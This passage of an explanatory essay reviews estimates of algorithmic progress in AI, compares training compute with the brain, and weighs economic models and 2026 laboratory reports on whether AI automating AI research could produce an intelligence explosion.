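At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per adjustable number, that is enough to train a network with about 125 million of these numbers on 2.5 billion tokens. The smallest GPT-2 is about that size, and its writing is grammatical but soon drifts off the subject. An AI group with a good workstation would have needed more than 500 years for the same training. The computers of the early 1990s were far too slow for the best general designs found so far, though McCarthy could still reply that a much better design exists and nobody has found it.

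### Measuring better methods

Algorithmic progress is usually measured as the factor by which the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Doubling hardware performance every two years would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period. They expected similar rates of algorithmic progress mainly in areas of AI that attract comparable investment.

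Language models are harder to measure, because any single test soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one score for each model. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(training computation) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share their methods and differ in how much computation went into them. On average k was 0.168. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

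e^(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6.

The factor is very uncertain, with a full range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Llama 2 alone gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. If extra computation does little, better methods must explain most of the improvement, so a small error in k has a big effect.

The equation has the same form as Murphy's Counterpoint, which Vinge had suggested in 1998 as the most likely barrier to the Singularity. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to a model's score, as he feared. Whether this is a barrier depends on how progress is measured. Ho and colleagues also found that the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a person, rises exponentially with its score. Together, their two formulas imply that ten times as much computation lets a model do tasks about four times as long, so progress on this measure can be very fast even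 if Vinge's rule holds.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, measures something slightly different, namely how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. For each score on a public index, it tracks the model that has reached that score with the least computation so far. The computation needed fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the results. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

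The results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the fuller version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic blamed the high figures on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. The post's author left both out and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other problems remain. Newer models may have trained for the tests, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

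Developers who are catching up can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so the computation needed to catch up can fall sharply without an equal fall in the computation needed to go beyond the best existing model.

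### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that better methods provide the same multiplier for small and large training runs. If this assumption is wrong, it makes little sense to ask how much of the progress came from computing power and how much from design.

An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible. Nearly all recent language models are Transformers, a type of network from 2017 that replaced the LSTM, a 1997 design, as the usual choice. Gundlach's group trained small Transformers and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer,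 although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

They could not properly test three other improvements, so they used published estimates. These were a factor of 2 for networks that use only some of their parts on each token, 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total was

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = about 76,

which is nowhere near 22,000.

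The group then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. At one level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations. There the switch to an early Transformer was worth a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance of size and text was worth 3.7, and everything else together was worth 2.6:

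352 × 3.7 × 2.6 = about 3,400.

Streamlining an aeroplane works in much the same way. It saves little fuel at low speed but a great deal at high speed, so an engineer who tested it only at low speed would think it hardly worth doing. Because the benefit depends on speed, nobody could divide a fast plane's performance into a share from its shape and a share from its engine.

The figure of 3,400 also gives a rough answer to Chislenko's worry about very fast insects. An LSTM that received all the computation of a large training run in 2023 would do only as well as a modern design with

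1.3 × 10²² / 3,400 = 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The CM-5 could have supplied that much computation in two years. On these numbers, the old design on the new computers and the new design on the old computers would have produced about equally weak models.

Greater scale can even make progress appear where nobody has invented anything. If developers keep using the same kind of Transformer but increase the computation they use for it about fourfold each year, its measured efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Its efficiency does not rise at all relative to a slightly simpler Transformer. A high rate of algorithmic progress in the past may therefore partly reflect the growth of computing power.

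The weakest part of the study is the extrapolation. Epoch AI noted that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extend the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch quoted a total gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ operations, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, which shows how sensitive the result is. Gundlach and colleagues admitted that LSTMs might scale better if people put as much effort into tuning them as they have into tuning Transformers. The growing advantage within the experiments is much better established than the factor of 352.

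Data is another possible source of the gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven text collections dating from 2019 to 2025. When training used 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest design gave only a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent. This partly supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters more than clever reasoning, though the knowledge came from filtering the web rather than from people typing in facts.

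Patel and Han thought the main value of work on model design was to make larger amounts of computation usable at all, since big training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to store more. Their experiments were too small to test either point.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
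| Gundlach and colleagues | Growing training runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | The best models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, best guess | 20× | 2–200× |

The low figures come from controlled experiments with small models, and the high ones from comparing models that companies have released. The experiments leave out much of what companies do, including training by reward after the model has learned from text. Comparisons of released models capture only part of that later training, because companies publish little about how much computation it takes. They also count any changes that improve only test results. A gain of several-fold a year is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though it is unclear how much of that gain would continue if training runs stopped growing.

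Computing power also affects which designs people discover. A University of Chicago group reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and confirm. A researcher with a small computer could have tried the Transformer and seen only a modest improvement. This supports Moravec's claim that faster machines help people find better methods, and Brooks's suspicion that slow machines had shaped earlier researchers' theories.

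### One training run and one lifetime

A second kind of parity compares the computation used to train a model with what a brain does over a lifetime. Carlsmith's figure for the brain comes to 10²⁴ operations in the first billion seconds of life, or about 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

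| Brain, operations per second | Operations in 10⁹ seconds | Lifetimes in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Lifetimes in Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 380 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 10²³ | 38 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 10²⁴ | 3.8 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.04 | 5 |

By Moravec's figure, language models passed this mark in 2020 with GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. That was fifteen years after BlueGene/L matched the brain's speed, and roughly when language models became widely useful, so total computation has been a better guide to what AI could do than the speed of the fastest machine. This timing may be partly luck, because estimates for the brain differ by far more than a factor of ten. But training computation has grown about fourfold a year, so each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by less than two years.

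A large model also learns very differently from a person. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Someone who hears ten million words a year has heard 200 million by age twenty, so the model needed tens of thousands of times as much language. It learned far more facts than any person knows, but people evidently learn a language from far fewer words.

Part of the difference may be that people also learn by looking. By Moravec's count, an eye detects about ten million edges and movements a second, or up to 10¹⁶ in 32 years, hundreds of times the number of tokens. But people born blind still learn to talk well, so sight can't be the whole explanation. The brain also starts with an evolved structure. Either way, by most estimates researchers have now matched the brain's computation but not how efficiently it learns from examples, which is a difference in design.

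### Vinge's window in late 2026

When Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023, the best language model was GPT-4, which nobody seriously considered generally superhuman. His window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left.

AI has changed a great deal since the first deadline. For each model, the research group METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Most of these tasks involve software, and employers expect a person to succeed much more than half the time.

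Tests have become obsolete just as quickly. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues wrote that the hardest tests were still well beyond the best models, and ranked the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult. The best score on that tier had been about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That result is evidence against the view that computers lack some ability needed for advanced mathematics.

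Whether Astra has general human-level intelligence is much more disputed. One argument concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. The same trained model gained 37 points when the software connecting it to the games changed, so a shortage of computing power in training cannot explain its lower score.

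Some critics think the whole approach is wrong. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, is less drastic. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research. He thinks design has become the bottleneck again because developers have already used so much computing power.

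The results of 2026 make the strongest form of LeCun's criticism hard to defend for mathematics and programming, where language models have kept improving. They provide much less evidence about robots, or about learning a new job over several months. People also mean different things by "human-level". The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), their median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050.

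Vinge was more accurate about the order of events than about his thirty-year deadline. Hardware first matched the middle estimates of the brain's computing power, and the most capable software came only after years of experiments on much more powerful machines. He was also right to expect no superhuman intelligence before 2005. It could still arrive by 2030, his outer limit, but only if progress is faster than many forecasters expect. In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, nearly two years after that limit.

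## Whether machine intelligence speeds its own growth

In 1998 Hanson asked for figures on whether hiring more hardware researchers made computers improve faster. Bloom, Jones and colleagues supplied some in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). By their count, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, research productivity in the chip industry fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

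Hanson was right about the past, since 18 times as many researchers did not make the doublings come 18 times faster. But the same figures are much weaker evidence against a runaway. Growing at 6.8 per cent a year, the research workforce took about 42 years to increase 18-fold. Chip density doubled every two years, or about 21 times in that period, while the workforce doubled only 4.2 times (2^4.2 ≈ 18). Each doubling of density therefore took about 15 per cent more research than the one before.

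The increasing work needed for each doubling of chip density is a serious problem for human engineers, who have to keep recruiting. It would be a small problem for engineers who ran on the chips they designed, because each doubling would also make them twice as fast. In Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law, if each doubling took 15 per cent more work than the last, the second would take 13.8 months instead of 12, and the whole infinite series would take about 56 months instead of 48. This calculation treats density as a stand-in for speed and ignores delays in factories, which are a better reason to doubt the scenario than the growing number of researchers.

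Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the study's title. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and one more doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is no surprise that each new doubling takes more people. This is a fair complaint about treating exponential growth as the natural state of things, but it does not affect whether a runaway would occur, which depends only on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the machines' ability.

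### The returns parameter

Economists express that comparison as a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times output doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If output and research both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research. For chips, r is about 21 / 4.2 = 5.

While people do the research, r determines only how fast the workforce has to grow to keep progress steady. Once the output itself does the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

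Suppose that 1,000 researcher-years of work have gone into an AI program, and that a fixed set of chips can run enough copies of it to do the work of 1,000 researchers. The copies can double the cumulative research in a year. If r, the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of research, is 2, the program is then four times as efficient, and the same chips do the work of 4,000 researchers. The next doubling takes 2,000 researcher-years, so the copies finish it in six months. If r is 0.5, the program becomes only 1.41 times as efficient, and the copies, now doing the work of 1,410 researchers, need 17 months for the next doubling.

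| r | First doubling of research | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

*Months for each doubling, if the copies become more efficient only at the end of each step.*

With r at 2, the steps add up to 24 months, when efficiency would be infinite and the model clearly no longer applies. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that such a result requires the time per generation of AI to shrink towards zero. A fixed delay therefore rules it out, as chip factories did for recursive Moore's law in Doug Jones's argument. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so developers would have to find improvements that do not need a new training run, or make training much quicker.

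A value of r barely above 1 also gives a very slow explosion. If r is 1.07, each step is only 5 per cent shorter than the last. If the first step takes a year, ten steps take about eight years.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate r for AI by comparing how fast its methods become more efficient with how fast the research workforce grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used growth of about 2.51-fold a year in efficiency and 2.36-fold a year in staff at the leading laboratories, which gives

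r = log(2.51) / log(2.36) = 1.07.

He was interested in how much computing power a finished model needs to do a task, because that determines how many artificial researchers a given set of chips can run. His main evidence was the fall in the computing power that open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Because this evidence covers few models over a short period, he combined it with three estimates of how efficiently developers train models. He also collected estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues; Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill; and Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Thomas Houlden and Daniel Eth.

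| Software | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
| Language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

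Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The uncertainty comes mainly from efficiency, since published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models run from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.55, at which the process fizzles out, and the highest gives an r of 3.5, at which it is faster than any in the table above.

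The number of chips for experiments also grew about as fast as the number of researchers, and some of the improvement in methods is due to the chips. If they account for half of it, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips would bring much less than r doublings of efficiency.

### The argument that software is enough

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that AI might keep accelerating even without more chips. They assumed that AI systems could already do all the work of AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more or better artificial researchers, who would improve the software again, and the cycle would continue as long as r stayed above 1. Their range for r was 1 to 4, so they took the possibility seriously.

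Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "software" to cover training algorithms, improvements made after the main training, and ways of using computing power while a model is running. Other parts of AI development, such as chips, could feed back in the same way. But a software feedback loop doesn't depend on factories, so it is the most likely to run quickly.

Davidson also expected a big jump at the start. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers are responsible for the biggest advances, while a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally capable AI. The jump determines how fast progress is at first, but whether it keeps getting faster depends on the returns parameter, r.

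A large enough jump in the number of researchers would matter even if r were low. If the number in the earlier example, with r at 0.5, suddenly rose a hundredfold to 100,000, the first doubling of cumulative research would take under four days. Each later doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the one before, yet after 26 months the software would be about 90 times as efficient. People living through those two years would probably still call it an explosion, even though progress would be slowing down the whole time.

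Both the jump and the runaway depend on research speeding up in proportion to the number of researchers, but a laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips cannot run more experiments than before.

### Researchers without more chips

The effect of extra researchers on a fixed supply of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, economists often write research effort as

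F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the number of researchers, human or artificial, both measured relative to their starting levels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
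| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

*Computing power stays the same throughout.*

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is below 1, the two are complements, and a million times as many researchers achieve hardly more than a hundred times as many would. They can think about each experiment for longer, but they soon run out of ways to make it more informative. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for the missing experiments by choosing better ones, or by testing ideas on small models and predicting what will happen in large ones.

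Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that if σ is above 1, a runaway in software alone can happen roughly when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if improvements become easier to find as the software gets better. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would already have been enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

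They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms can easily replace people with chips, they should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. With σ at 2.58, halving the relative price of computing would make a firm use six times as much of it per employee, whereas with σ at zero the firm would not change the ratio.

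Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. But they also tried replacing computing power in the model with the number of experiments it could support near the size of the best current models. As models grow, each of these experiments takes more computing power, so a laboratory with ten times the chips may not be able to run any more of them. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

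The two versions disagree because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell relative to wages, and the other uses the price of an experiment on a model near the frontier, which rose.

The data cannot show which version is better. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the firms used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of experiments constant by assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent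 for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could make both wrong.

Even the first version's estimate is uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, they got 0.89 instead of 2.58. They described the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, though the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. The firms also chose among ordinary combinations of staff and chips, so their choices are weak evidence about a laboratory with a million artificial researchers and no more chips than it has today.

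The evidence that better methods bring larger gains at large scale favours the second version, since researchers would have to test such methods on large models. It also raises a problem that clever experiments cannot solve. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which ability depends on methods A and training computation T as

C = min(A, T) × T.

Better methods improve the models only until A reaches T. After that, any further improvements artificial researchers made to the methods would not make the models better until somebody built more computers for training. Nobody knows how close the real relationship is to this extreme.

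### The work that only people can do

Most estimates of r also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on tasks that AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Runaway growth requires both to improve quickly, because the tasks left to people would limit progress if only efficiency improved, and the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability did.

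In his model, the tasks that remain put a ceiling on research even if artificial labour is unlimited. With his central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another (an elasticity of 0.61), the ceiling is

(share of tasks left to people)^(−2.56)

times the original output. Automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating nine tenths allows about 370-fold. People gain more than one might expect from partial automation because they can all move to the tasks that are left.

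To estimate how fast capability improves, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. He calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. After he removed the part of the trend due to more training computation, capability had a return of 3.45. Efficiency had a return of 1.07, so it was the more likely obstacle.

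He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges he chose. The more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. His model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so even if both conditions hold, an explosion could fail to happen for the reasons Whitfill and Wu examined.

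### How strong the loop was in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which is the same as r;
- the extra research that results from one more point of AI ability;
- the points of ability gained from better methods.

If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates without additional people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the combined test score of Ho and colleagues. They set r to 1 because the efficiency of methods and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. Doubling the efficiency of the methods adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep up the pace, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research, or add about 15 per cent for each point.

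The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In an Anthropic survey from 2026, its own staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is

log(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent a point. The loop would therefore have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold gain, which is self-reported, is very likely too high.

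METR's survey of technical workers, not drawn from any single laboratory, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures are closer to the truth for AI researchers, the loop would have to be about three and a half to seven times as strong. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) similarly concludes that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, though Naam says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

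An average over 16 points probably understates the latest part of the trend, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which did not help them. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. On the more generous estimate, even a modest further increase in the feedback would be enough to start one.

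The acceleration might not last, however. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the loop is strong for a while and then weakens as less remains for AI to improve. They also think AI may accelerate in narrow tasks where answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving as fast at the rest of the economy's work.

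Assuming a fixed supply of chips, by contrast, leaves out a source of acceleration. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and this wider loop can keep progress accelerating when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The wider loop is slower because data centres take time to build, and public opposition can hold it back. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

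*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before a better model makes research more productive. A laboratory has to test the model, release it to its staff and change how they work. Some of the potential gain is lost during these steps, and a long delay can make a strong feedback loop look weak for months.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence comes from companies describing their own work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a progression from people writing code by hand to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It said that models able to build their successors were still to come, but gave no date. The company also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. It said that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people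 in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and Anthropic chose which decisions to compare.

Anthropic's more ambitious measure is an index of the share of research that Claude does with only general supervision. The company divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far each was automated. By August 2026 the share was 26 per cent, up from 1 per cent in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

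The 26 per cent share is less striking than how fast it grew. If those tasks were fully automated in Tadepalli's sense, his formula would limit the speed-up in research to a factor of 2.2, even with unlimited artificial labour. In March, shortly before Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain, the limit would have been a gain of only about 3 per cent. Either the staff overestimated their gain, or AI was already helping a great deal with tasks it did not lead.

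The index also provides a rough test of Tadepalli's estimate for capability. METR's horizons had been doubling about every 131 days, so his method predicts that the work left to people would shrink by about two thirds between March and August. Anthropic's index shows a drop of about a quarter. If the index measured the same thing as his model, the return on capability would be about 1 instead of 3.45, and the tasks left to people would be as likely an obstacle as efficiency. However, five months of ratings by the company's own models are limited evidence, and leading a task is a stricter standard than completing it half the time.

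OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, because the same chips could have run experiments. But this computing power is also a research input. If a laboratory greatly increases its inputs but its methods improve only as fast as before, it is getting less progress from each unit of input.

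Whether progress has sped up depends on the measure. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. Naam saw no sign of acceleration yet, and read OpenAI's data as showing that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas thought progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it cost more than the last. METR, which had access to Anthropic's unpublished data, was confident that an acceleration in late 2025 had not come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

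METR's guess is the strongest evidence so far that the loop is having a noticeable effect, because it comes from people outside the company. It is still hard to check, since it relies on private data and on an index that Anthropic designed. It also covers only the acceleration, not progress as a whole. If a laboratory had been gaining 10 points a year and was now gaining 15, AI would account for 4 of the extra 5 points, and people and chips for nearly all of the other 11. An acceleration may also be a single jump, of the kind Hanson described in 1998, rather than one that sustains itself.

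In autumn 2026, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. They wrote that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who develop the most advanced models, and compress years of progress into months. InfoCom reported that they also accepted that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns might prevent an explosion, much the same obstacles that the economists had been trying to measure.

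The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects them to give way suddenly. He notes that models went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to, in his account, solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, and he thinks AI research resembles mathematics in rewarding persistence and many attempts. But a computer can check a formal proof without training anything, while much of AI research requires training a model to test an idea. The comparison works best for jobs such as making a program use its chips more efficiently, where a machine can test each attempt within minutes. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast this way. A new kind of network might bring a much larger gain, but testing it would take a large training run.
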